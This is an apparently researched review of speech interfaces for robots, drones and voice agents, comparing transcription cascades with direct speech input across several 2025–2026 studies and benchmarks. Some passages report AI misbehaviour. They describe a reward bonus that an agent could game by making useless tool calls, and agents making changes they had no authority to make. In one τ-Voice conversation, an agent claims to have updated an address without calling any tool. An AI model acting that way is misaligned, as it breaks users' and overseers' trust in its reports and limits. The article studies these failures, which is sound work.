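1. Software cuts the incoming sound into utterances, and a speech recogniser called Parakeet transcribes each one locally.
2. The text enters the same planning program as a typed instruction would. There, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash turns it into a sequence of skills from a list of seven, such as tidying pillows or fetching a snack. If any part of the request isn't on the list, it rejects the whole request.
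3. The robot announces the plan and waits for the user to confirm it.
4. For each skill, the low-level policy receives a fixed sentence, such as "Navigate to the couch and tidy the pillows."

The low-level policy learned by imitation and needed no speech recordings, so the team could replace the recogniser without retraining the policy. A misheard word does no harm if the planner still picks the right skill. If the planner picks the wrong one, the user can reject the plan.

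These advantages follow from the design, and Tao and colleagues did not measure them. Their policies averaged about 80% task progress, but the team trained a separate policy for each task in those tests. They also acknowledge that they have not systematically evaluated how well the planner combines skills.

### How VLAS learned to follow speech

*VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language-action model that accepts both speech and text. It uses the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper to turn sound into vectors, but omits the decoder that would turn those vectors into text. The encoder produces 1,500 vectors per command, which the software joins in groups of five to make 300. A small network then converts these into the kind of vectors that LLaVA, an existing vision-language model, uses for words. LLaVA receives them together with the camera images and outputs the arm's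 next movements.

Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to transcribe audiobook recordings. Only the connecting network changed.
2. The model answered written and spoken questions about pictures, and practised more transcription. Everything except the speech and image encoders changed. A text-to-speech program had produced the 185,000 spoken questions.
3. The model learned to copy recorded movements of a simulated robot arm. The recordings came with 389 different written instructions, which the team converted to speech in 500 synthetic voices. Half of the training examples used speech and half used text.

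The CALVIN benchmark gives the robot five instructions in a row, and the table shows how many it completed on average. The "text policy" is the same kind of model trained without speech.

| Policy | Input | Instructions completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text policy | Correct text | 3.80 |
| VLAS | Correct text | 3.74 |
| VLAS | Synthetic speech, new voices | 3.70 |
| VLAS | Speech recorded from ten people | 3.61 |
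| Text policy | Whisper's transcripts of synthetic speech | 3.13 |

VLAS completed almost as many instructions with direct speech input as with text, while the text policy completed 0.67 fewer on average when it received transcribed speech. Another text policy, RoboFlamingo, had a similar drop, from 4.09 to 3.41. RoboFlamingo's result also supports an argument for cascades, because it worked with speech without any retraining.

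But the comparison favours VLAS, which had trained on robot commands in hundreds of voices, whereas Whisper was a general-purpose recogniser. Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to this specialised training. A fairer comparison would use a recogniser fine-tuned on the same recordings. After its second training phase, VLAS had a word error rate of 2.79% on audiobooks, against 2.7% for Whisper, so it was no better at recognising speech in general. It also scored 50.8% on a set of spoken questions about pictures, compared with 62.0% when the same questions were written.

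VLAS was also slower than the text policy, producing 2.5 actions per second instead of 3.6, so a movement of 90 actions would take 36 seconds instead of 25. This is probably because the model has to process 300 speech vectors every time it chooses actions, while a written command needs only a few. A cascade transcribes the command once and then runs at the faster rate.

### Whose cup?

If several people live with a robot, "please pick up my cup" means a different cup depending on who says it. VLAS uses a separate, pretrained network to extract a voiceprint, a set of features that identifies the speaker. The software looks up the voiceprint in a database and retrieves a written note about that person, such as which cup is theirs. The policy then receives the speech, the note and the camera images together.

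Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation with 39 new synthetic voices. The tasks depended on who owned an object, on the speaker's preferences, or on both.

| Policy | Ownership tasks | Average over all task types |
|---|---|---|
| VLAS with the lookup | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| VLAS without the lookup | 15.4% | 16.0% |
| Text policy with the lookup | 97.4% | 82.0% |
| Text policy without the lookup | 17.9% | 19.2% |

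The lookup accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Raw speech alone did not help VLAS choose the right cup, as expected, since a voice doesn't reveal who owns what. The text policy with the lookup did about as well as VLAS on ownership tasks, and in a scene that neither policy had trained on, it averaged 62.2% against 55.1% for VLAS. The text policy apparently received the correct text, so recognition errors would lower the scores of a real cascade, in which a speech recognizer supplies the text.

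Speaker identity can therefore be a useful part of a command, but a policy doesn't need raw speech to use it. A cascade can send the same recording to a speaker identifier and a speech recogniser, then give the policy both results as text.

### Thirty-two vectors for π0.5

Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, added speech input to π0.5, a successor to the π0 model used in Hi Robot. They also kept Whisper's encoder and left it unchanged during training, but they compressed its output much further, from 1,500 vectors to 32. Each of the 32 is a weighted average of the originals:

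z_k = w_k,1·h_1 + w_k,2·h_2 + … + w_k,1500·h_1500

Here h_1 to h_1500 are the encoder's vectors after a small network has converted them to the format π0.5 uses. The weights w depend on how well each vector matches a pattern learned during training. One of the 32 averages could, for example, draw mostly on the part of the recording that names the object.

In the first training stage, the original model received 100,000 written instructions, while the new model received the same instructions as synthetic speech and learned to match the original's internal outputs. In the second stage, the new model learned robot tasks from demonstrations. The team kept the original weights fixed and trained small added modules called adapters, one for speech and one for text and actions.

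The next table shows success rates on two parts of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| System | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, then π0.5 | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Direct speech, training voices | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Direct speech, new accents | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Direct speech with a single shared adapter, new accents | 68.4% | 38.0% |

Separate adapters clearly helped with new accents. Even with familiar voices, the direct system failed 2.5 times as often as the cascade on one set of tasks and 2.8 times as often on the other, though Nan and colleagues call its success competitive. It's unclear whether the cascade's scores include transcription errors, because they describe that system as Whisper plus a "text oracle", a term that usually means correct text.

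The time saving is clearer. The first action came after 109 milliseconds instead of 324, and almost all of the difference was the time Whisper took to write the transcript. But this saves only about a fifth of a second per command, or about 2% of a ten-second job. The measurements were also made on an H100, a data-centre processor that few robots carry.

VLAS beat its cascade but the π0.5 system did not, perhaps partly because the cascades differed. Whisper's transcripts greatly reduced the performance of the VLAS team's text policy, whereas the cascade in the later π0.5 study succeeded about 95% of the time, which left little room for direct speech input to do better.

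### Free speech to a drone

The commands in both robot studies were complete sentences, mostly in synthetic voices. People guiding a moving machine speak less neatly. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (Henry, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) used VoiceStick, a collection of about two hours of spontaneous French speech from 29 pairs of students. In each pair, one student, the guide, saw a virtual copy of the room with a target in it. The other could not see the target and flew a small drone with a gamepad, relying on the guide's voice. Some commands were simple, such as "Avance" (forward), but others changed halfway, as in "Euh... vas à gauche, non à droite" (uh, go left, no, right).

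The researchers trained networks to sort each recording into one of seven categories: six directions and "no command". The best direct system used a speech encoder specialised for French and was also trained to match the vector that a language model produced from the written transcript. They compared it with a cascade, in which Whisper transcribed the recording and a text classifier categorised the transcript.

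| System | Simple commands | Full test set | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with correct transcripts | 96% | 92% | 22 ms |
| Best direct system | 93% | 82% | 7 ms |
| Cascade | 79% | 59% | 202 ms |

Accuracy falls more sharply from simple commands to free speech than these figures show, because 250 of the 412 recordings in the full set are simple commands. If each system handled those as accurately as it did in the simple-command test, accuracy on the other 162 was about 65% for direct input, 28% for the cascade and 86% for the correct transcripts. Direct input did this well with only one encoder. Its average across all the encoders tested was 64% on the full set, compared with an average of 52% for the cascades.

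Transcription errors must be the main cause of the cascade's poor results, because the same text classifier scored 96% on simple commands with correct transcripts and 79% with Whisper's. Henry and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain the results, since Whisper got only 6.64% of words wrong, but a low word error rate can hide their effect when many commands are as short as "Avance".

Skipping the transcript introduces other errors. In one recording, the direct system classified "à gauche" (to the left) as "up", apparently because the speaker's vowel in "gauche" resembled the one in "haut" (up). The system's confidence was only 0.48, and low confidence was common among its errors. Rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.636 would catch 72.7% of the errors. Henry and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't slow the interaction, but a quarter of the correct predictions also fall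 below their threshold. With 82 of 100 commands classified correctly, about 66 would pass, 5 of them misclassified, and the guide would have to repeat the other 34.

Saving nearly 200 milliseconds matters more for a drone than for a robot tidying pillows. Henry and colleagues cite a limit of 100 milliseconds for stable remote control. However, the system took 7 milliseconds only on a graphics processor, and took 106 on an ordinary processor. Timing also starts only when the recording is complete, so it excludes the time the guide spends speaking.

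The study measured how well the classifier interpreted commands. It did not test whether the drone reached its target, because the classifier never flew it. The correct labels were also hard to establish, because the human pilots made a different movement from the one requested in 16.1% of the simple commands. Against the pilots' actual movements, every system scored about 63%, including the one given correct transcripts, so the researchers corrected the labels by hand.

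The seven categories also omit distance, so "go slightly to the left" and "move far to the left" count as the same command. Henry, Graff and colleagues (2026, *OAA*) found in a follow-up study of these flights that 58% of the guides' utterances came in the final phase, when the drone was making small adjustments near the target. Words like "a little" were about twice as frequent then as at the start of the flight, so the missing distance information matters most in this final phase.

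### What happens to the tone of voice

None of these three studies tested whether tone changed what the system did, though supporters of direct input also argue that it preserves tone. Two of the studies trained the speech network to match the output of a model that had read the text, so a shout and a murmur with the same words had the same target. Training this way tends to make the network discard the difference. The earlier experiments with tone as feedback also did not settle whether tone adds anything useful to the words.

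*RoboOmni* combines dialogue, environmental sounds and camera images to infer what someone wants when they haven't given an explicit command. A transcript of the dialogue would omit the environmental sounds.

### Reading, logging and correcting

A transcript gives people something to check. A language model recovered many of the surgical assistant's commands by repairing their transcripts, but none of the robot studies here measured how many mistakes a person would catch by reading the transcript.

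A transcript can also protect privacy. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends transcribing speech on the device where possible and sending only transcripts or summaries elsewhere. It also reports that recognisers still do worse with older people's speech in noisy homes. Another review, *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), lists background noise, overlapping speech and unfamiliar accents as continuing problems for speech recognition on robots. Policies that take raw speech start from the same microphone signal, and neither VLAS nor the π0.5 system reports a test with background noise.

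*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) combines the two approaches in a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. After a wake phrase, a language model receives the raw audio and fills in a form with the object, the destination and a transcript. A separate program then checks, for example, that the request is unambiguous and the object is visible. If the request passes, the policy receives a fixed instruction, as on Pixel. The system handled 55 of 60 test commands correctly, although one author spoke all 60. It completed 16 of 20 deliveries.

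The log is useful, but the language model writes the transcript alongside its decision, so the transcript could be correct even when the chosen object is wrong. The form is better to check because it determines what the arm does.

A small detector on the device listens continuously for "stop" and halts the arm without going through the language model. It worked in all 20 tests, and the arm stopped moving a median of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. A robot can therefore react quickly to its most urgent command even if all other commands go through a slow cascade.

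A robot could also run a direct system and a cascade together and compare their outputs. On the simple drone commands, Henry and colleagues' best direct system and the cascade never failed on the same recording, so they were right whenever they agreed. They would have disagreed on about 28% of commands, the sum of their error rates. Asking the operator to repeat that many would be tiresome in flight but could be worthwhile before an action that the robot can't undo.

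## Does the request survive the voice interface?

The effect of speech alone is easier to measure in software agents, because they don't have to control a robot arm or a drone. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, the abstract of a conference talk, gives results on 278 tasks from *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of customer-service agents. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text conversations, while leading voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic audio. But the voice agents ran on other models, so these figures don't separate the effect of speech from the effect of changing the model.

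### One agent, several voice interfaces

In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the voice interface, the software that turns the operator's speech into text for the agent. They used 60 command-line tasks from the WildClawBench benchmark and 351 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. A language model rewrote each task's written instructions to be read aloud, with file names and paths spelled out, and reviewers checked that the task was still the same. Speakers recorded 32 hours of these instructions. The agent received whatever text the interface produced, and each benchmark's own grader scored the result.

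The table shows average scores in percent. Whisper, Parakeet and the Qwen system are speech recognisers, while Gemini is a general model that also accepts audio.

| What the agent received | WildClawBench, synthetic speech | OSWorld, human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original written instruction | 40.8 | 61.8 |
| Correct text of the spoken version | 36.4 | not tested |
| Parakeet | 24.2 | 56.3 |
| Whisper | not tested | 56.1 |
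| Qwen recogniser | not tested | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 58.5 |
| Gemini | 40.8 | 58.9 |

On WildClawBench, Parakeet's transcription mistakes lowered the agent's score by a third compared with the correct text. Gemini's transcripts did not measurably lower it. The agent scored four points higher with them than with the correct text, but that difference is about as large as the variation between repeated rounds, so it probably reflects chance.

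The losses on OSWorld were only three to six points. One likely reason is that its instructions are shorter, so they have fewer details to lose. Reading one aloud took a median of 12 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for WildClawBench. The agents also differed between the two benchmarks, and the WildClawBench runs used synthetic speech because running the agent on all ten human recordings of each task would have cost ten times as much.

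### Scoring the details a transcript keeps

Chiba and colleagues also scored the transcripts directly, because running an agent on hundreds of long tasks is slow and a failure may have nothing to do with speech.

Each task is split into intentions, the smallest requirements in the instruction that the grader scores separately. The 60 WildClawBench tasks contain 549 intentions, between 2 and 46 per task. A language model compares the transcript with the task's intentions and labels each one as retained, changed, omitted or unresolved. Changed and omitted intentions count as lost. Because 3% of all intentions are unresolved, the score is a range.

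The next step is to work out what the grader would award an agent that did everything right except for the lost intentions:

N = q(retained intentions) / q(all intentions)

Here q is the grader's score for a set of satisfied intentions, minus the task's score when none are satisfied. Chiba and colleagues call N the native projection because it keeps the grader's own rules.

An invented example shows why those rules matter. Suppose an operator says "Open the budget file for 2025, add up the March column and save the total in a file called totals", which is 20 words. The grader gives nothing unless the agent opens the right file. If it does, the right month earns 0.6 and the right name for the new file earns 0.4:

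score = file × (0.6 × month + 0.4 × name)

Each term in the formula is 1 if the agent got that detail right and 0 otherwise. If the recogniser writes "2021" for "2025", the score is zero even though the transcript is 95% correct.

A second measure, Shapley retention, gives each intention a fixed weight by dividing every part of the score equally among the intentions needed to earn it. The 0.6 for the month also requires the right file, so the file and the month get 0.3 each. The 0.4 for the name requires the right file too, so the file and the name get 0.2 each. The total weights are 0.5 for the file, 0.3 for the month and 0.2 for the name.

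| Misheard word | Word error rate | Intentions kept | Shapley retention | Native projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2025" | 5% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| "March" | 5% | 67% | 70% | 40% |
| "totals" | 5% | 67% | 80% | 60% |

Word error rate is the same in all three cases, although the consequences differ greatly.

To test the measures, Chiba and colleagues compared them with the agent's actual scores on 50 tasks through ten interfaces. They left out the safety tasks, where losing a harmful request can improve the score. Across the 500 combinations, the native projection had a correlation of 0.47 with the agent's score, against 0.22 for word accuracy, so the two measures account for about 22% and 5% of the variation in score. The extra work may be unnecessary for comparing whole interfaces. When the researchers averaged over all tasks, the best general-purpose measure of transcript quality had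 a correlation of 0.92, and the native projection 0.87.

Better transcripts didn't always lead to better results. Chiba and colleagues had a language model repair Parakeet's transcripts using terms from the files the agent could see. Over the 50 tasks, the average native projection rose from 8% to 23%, but the agent's score stayed at about 23%. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant files, the agent's score rose from 41% to 52%.

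The agent scored 23% on unrepaired transcripts, which is odd because their native projection was only 8% and assumes an ideal agent. The projection subtracts points that a task awards regardless of the instruction, which may explain part of the difference. The agent can also recover some details by itself. If it is told to open the 2021 budget and the folder contains only the 2025 one, it may guess correctly.

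*EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, also suggests that a few words decide the outcome. Cascades that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of key details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

### Deciding whether to act at all

An agent can make a mistake even with a perfect transcript if the words weren't meant for it. An assistant in smart glasses, for example, picks up the wearer's requests, the wearer's muttering and the conversation at the next table. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces VGBench, a test of whether models that take direct speech input can tell these apart. For each of its 1,018 items, the model must stay silent, call a software tool or give an answer.

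- In 395 recordings, one person says something to the assistant and something else to a person nearby. The model should respond only to the remark addressed to the assistant.
- In 223 recordings, someone thinks aloud in words that resemble a command, for instance while planning or being sarcastic. The model should stay silent.
- In 400 pairs, the same command comes once from the wearer, close to the microphone, and once from a different, more distant voice after a pause of 0.6 seconds. The model should obey the wearer and ignore the bystander.

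The table gives results for five models without special training, in percent.

| Model | Picks the right tool for the wearer | Stays silent for the bystander | Stays silent when someone thinks aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96 | 1 | 22.4 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84 | 0 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77 | 1 | 57.0 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 53 | 14 | 30.5 |

Step-Audio-R1.1 recognised commands best but ignored the bystander in only 1% of cases. Kimi-Audio ignored the bystander most often but missed nearly half of the wearer's commands. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that never acted would ignore the bystander every time.

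Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Omni on about 80% of the items, mixed with ordinary voice-assistant examples, and tested it on the remaining items. The first stage of training was supervised.

The second stage used reinforcement learning with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model responds several times, and GRPO compares the reward r_i of each response with the rest of the group:

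A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive A_i more likely. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose a model obeys every command, whoever gives it. Its responses to the wearer all earn +1 and its responses to the bystander all earn −1, so if these were separate groups, the model would learn nothing from either group alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore put both versions of a command into one group. With two responses to each version, the rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1 and the mean is 0, so training makes the model more likely to obey the wearer and less likely to obey the bystander.

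| Correct behaviour, in percent | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent for the bystander | 0.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| Right tool for the wearer | 81.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Responds only to the remark addressed to it | 53.2 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| Silent when someone thinks aloud | 50.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement with bystanders but hardly helped with thinking aloud. After the reinforcement-learning stage, the system correctly stayed silent for one more of the 80 bystander commands and responded correctly to two more addressed remarks. The eight-point gain on thinking aloud is larger, but it comes from a small test set and a single training run. No run used ordinary groups for comparison, so the benefit of pairing is unknown.

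The 91.3% overstates how well the model recognises a stranger. In training, the bystander was always farther away than the wearer, so the model could partly rely on distance to tell the two apart. When Zhang and colleagues moved the bystander close to the microphone, the supervised model stayed silent for only 35% of commands without a pause and 50% of those with one. Retraining on a mixture of near and far voices raised these figures to 66% and 83%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary tool requests from 90% to 83%. Someone sitting beside the wearer could therefore still trigger many actions.

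### Practising on a simulated caller

A customer-service agent also has to hold a conversation, which gives it more chances to mishear and to recover. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, trained such an agent by reinforcement learning on spoken conversations. Thousands of practice calls with real people would be impractical, so a second copy of the same model, Qwen3-Omni, plays the caller and stays fixed during training. It receives a scenario with a personality, a goal and the facts the caller knows, and it produces speech directly. The agent listens and decides at each step whether to speak or use a tool, for example to look up an order or change a flight.

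Fan and colleagues first compared the untrained agent's spoken and written conversations on the same tasks. The agent misheard a detail in 32% of spoken conversations and got one wrong in 2% of written ones. Typically, it got one digit of a postcode or one character of an order number wrong. The lookup then failed, and the agent often repeated the same request until it ran out of steps.

The reward for a conversation comes from an existing text benchmark, τ²-bench. It is a product of conditions, each worth 1 or 0:

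R = r₁ × r₂ × …

The reward is zero unless every condition is met. For example, the customer database must end up exactly as it should, and the caller must have heard the required information.

GRPO works poorly with such a reward. The agent attempts each task four times, and at first it usually fails all four, so all four rewards are 0 and there is nothing to compare. Only 16% of these groups of four were useful for training. Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 for every tool call that worked and subtracted 0.1 for every one that failed. Four failed attempts might now earn 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent learns to act more as it did in the best of them. The share of useful groups rose to 99.6%.

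This bonus has the same weakness as the spoken praise that sent the corridor robot in circles. A tool call earns 0.1 even if it achieves nothing. If every call used one of the 50 permitted steps, an agent that looked up the same record 50 times would get a return of about 3.95 with γ = 0.99, compared with about 1.9 for one that finished the task in ten successful calls. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The trained agent doesn't seem to make useless calls to collect the bonus, since it averaged slightly fewer turns than before (24 instead of 26).

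A more serious worry is that the agent learned patterns specific to the simulator. The simulated caller and the agent are copies of one model, so the caller may pronounce and phrase things in ways that are unusually easy for the agent to follow. For this reason, Fan and colleagues took their main results from *τ-Voice*, which has a different simulated caller, different voices, telephone-quality sound and separate scoring software.

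| Measure on the outside test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Airline tasks completed | 24% | 62% |
| Retail tasks completed | 45% | 73% |
| Telecom tasks completed | 4% | 24% |
| Made a change it had no authority to make | 23% | 10% |
| Recovered after mishearing something | 42% | 62% |

The agent had also learned to ask callers to spell their names and to try another way of finding a record when the first one failed, although neither is part of the reward. Both would be useful with human callers too.

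The test rules out the simplest form of overfitting, in which the agent can deal only with the caller it trained with. But it uses the same tasks as the training environment, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle new kinds of request. Both callers are language models that follow a scenario, and Fan and colleagues report no test with people, who interrupt, forget their order number and change their minds.

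Better speech recognition may also matter less for other voice agents. Fan and colleagues attribute most failures to misheard details, but the raters for *τ-Voice* found that logic errors were the most common problem in tasks that text models completed but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. Logic errors accounted for 13 of the 43 cases, and transcription errors for 10.

### Voice commands for drone swarms

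A misheard digit usually causes a failed lookup on a phone call, but in a military order it could kill someone. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software that lets one person direct a group of drones, boats and ground vehicles in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one.

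One of the Pentagon's sample commands is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an unmanned surface vessel). If the software transcribes "east" as "west", the boats end up 10 kilometres from where the commander wants them. Another sample command, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the transcript omits "unless", that could change when they act. In the experiments with damaged transcripts described in the introduction, errors in numbers and negations did the most harm.

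According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, at least two of the selected entries include OpenAI's technology, but only for this translation step. It would turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not entered the contest itself and that two of its partners had chosen to use its open-source model. In one entry, the defence contractor Applied Intuition supplies the interface and a company called Noda AI supplies the software that controls the drones.

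Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be used only for translation. That limit keeps the model from making tactical decisions, but a mistranslated order still changes what the drones do.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company notified the government on 11 February and that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google cited a lack of resources, according to *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА* on the Russian technology site CNews. SpaceX and xAI also entered the contest, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

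The contest was supposed to last six months but had not finished by late November. On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Evaluators have tested entries live and considered whether they reduce the operator's workload (ExecutiveGov, *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*).

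The competitors have not published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the systems were trained with reinforcement learning, how often they misinterpret an order, or what happens when they do.

### Confirmation before action

An obvious safeguard is read-back, where the system states what it understood and the operator approves or corrects it. US Special Operations Command asked for part of this in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Voice Control at the Edge* (2022), a list of requirements for voice-controlled drones. The system had to confirm that it had received a command, report input it had not understood, and show on a screen which aircraft the command was for. But the drone also had to start acting within 3 seconds of a command, and ideally within 0.1 seconds, which is too short for a person to hear a read-back and object.

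*В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* (Vesti.ru, 2026) describes a Russian system, shown at a drone congress in St Petersburg in October 2026, that accepts spoken or typed orders for groups of air and ground robots. The system checks whether the robots can carry out the orders, divides the mission among them, and reportedly starts it only after the operator confirms. CNews quotes a representative of the engineering centre as saying that this confirmation is manual. If so, a bystander can't launch a mission by saying "yes", which is an advantage given how poorly the models in VGBench ignored bystanders. Both accounts rely on the developers' description and include no test results.

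How much confirmation helps depends on how many mistakes operators catch, and none of these accounts gives a figure. The closest is from SpeechGym, where the agent recovered from 62% of its mishearings, but the caller was simulated and some of those recoveries didn't involve asking the caller anything. Even if operators caught nine out of ten mistakes, software that misread 5% of orders would still get one order in 200 wrong.

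Operators can check a read-back of details they supplied themselves, such as "5 kilometers east", but not of details the system looked up. *EVA-Bench* gives the example of a caller who has no way of noticing that the confirmation code they hear is wrong. Similarly, if a drone system read out the coordinates of "Line Bravo", most operators couldn't tell whether they were right. A line in the wrong place on a map would be easier to spot.

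Like the form VoiceGuard fills in, the read-back has to come from the instructions the system is about to send. In one conversation from *τ-Voice*, the agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" but had not called any tool.

Some orders leave an important decision to the software after the operator has confirmed them. An operator can confirm that the vehicles should wait unless a threat crosses Line Bravo, but the software later determines what counts as a threat. The vehicles may be out of contact by then, since connections will fail at times, according to the contest guidance quoted by Breaking Defense. The guidance requires the system to show operators realistically when they can communicate with the vehicles and what the vehicles will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

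## Do the robot's actions depend on the instruction?

A policy can ignore an instruction even when the robot receives it word for word, and a high success rate doesn't rule this out. Suppose a robot learned by copying recordings in which every scene with a cup came with the instruction "pick up the cup", even though there was often a plate on the table too. A policy that ignores language and grasps the cup whenever it sees one would match every recording. It would also succeed in every test that pairs scenes and instructions in the same way, and fail only when someone asks for the plate.

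Imitation learning does nothing to discourage this. If the image o already determines the instruction ℓ, a policy that uses both predicts the demonstrator's actions no better than one that uses the image alone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as a limit:

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. In the cup recordings, that uncertainty is zero. If half the requests had been for the plate, it would be one bit, which is enough to choose between two objects.

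Lian and colleagues also trained a policy without any instructions on the four parts of LIBERO and compared it with one that had them.

| Part of LIBERO | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task, so the policy can infer the task from the picture. The two policies' results differ clearly only on Goal, where several tasks share the same scene.

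### The instruction-swap test

An instruction-swap test keeps the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changes only the command. For the table with the cup and the plate, four kinds of policy would score as follows.

| Policy | Success when asked for the cup | Success when asked for the plate | Average | Pairs with both commands followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the command | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
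| Ignores the command and takes the cup | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Follows the command on half its runs, otherwise takes the cup | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Picks an object at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A policy that ignores every word still averages 50%, so the share of pairs in which the robot follows both instructions is the better measure. A random policy passes more pairs than one that always takes the cup, so a score below chance suggests that the robot habitually chooses the same object. The robot must also be able to reach and handle both objects, or it could fail for lack of skill. Language2Drive ran a test of this kind with paired driving commands.

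Many robot policies score below chance. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them in simulated scenes with several possible targets. The policies followed every command in 3.9% of 1,000 starting arrangements, whereas random choice would have done so in 16%. The commands were clear enough to follow, since an agent built on the general-purpose model GPT-6 followed them all in 88% of 50 arrangements. The policies also had the necessary skills, as nine of the ten could usually complete at least nine of ten related training tasks.

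In 68% of arrangements, a policy moved the same object first whatever the command. Its choice of object seems to come from the scripted demonstrations. On three training tasks, the policies preferred the block that the demonstrations handled first, and five of six policies never moved the blue block first in 100 runs where they were told to. Ordinary success rates therefore depend on whether the command matches the policies' preference. Success was 77.0% in a scene where the command specified the smaller block, which the policies preferred, and 1.2% in one where it specified the block on the plate.

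### The word is in the network, but the arm goes elsewhere

Such policies might not register the words. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on four models in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Two, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

The researchers kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction in one of three ways. They named a different object in the scene, so that "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became a request for the milk. They replaced the names of objects with random nouns, such as "volcano". Or they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence.

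The next table shows what happened when the instruction named another visible, reachable object. The simulated tests used ten LIBERO scenes with six objects each, and the real-world tests used six scenes.

| Model and setting | Went for the requested object | Completed the task with it | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
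| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, all four models succeeded in at least 98% of simulated runs on the same tasks.

The words still influenced the models' behaviour, so a policy can be sensitive to language without obeying it. When the models received an unrelated sentence, success at the original task fell to between 49% and 87%. On the Goal tasks, where training had offered a choice within each scene, success fell to between 4% and 12%.

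To find out whether the networks had registered the new target, Jiang and colleagues used linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They averaged a network's internal activity at the positions of the instruction's words, which gave a vector h. The probe then calculated a score for every object and picked the highest:

score(object) = w_object · h + b_object

The researchers fitted the probe's weights, w and b, on some combinations of scene and command and tested it on others. It identified the requested object almost perfectly, even in networks that went for a different one.

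The probe reads the positions where the word "milk" entered the network, so it shows only that the word survives there, not that the network has connected it with the carton on the table. In one example, the command changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot grasped.

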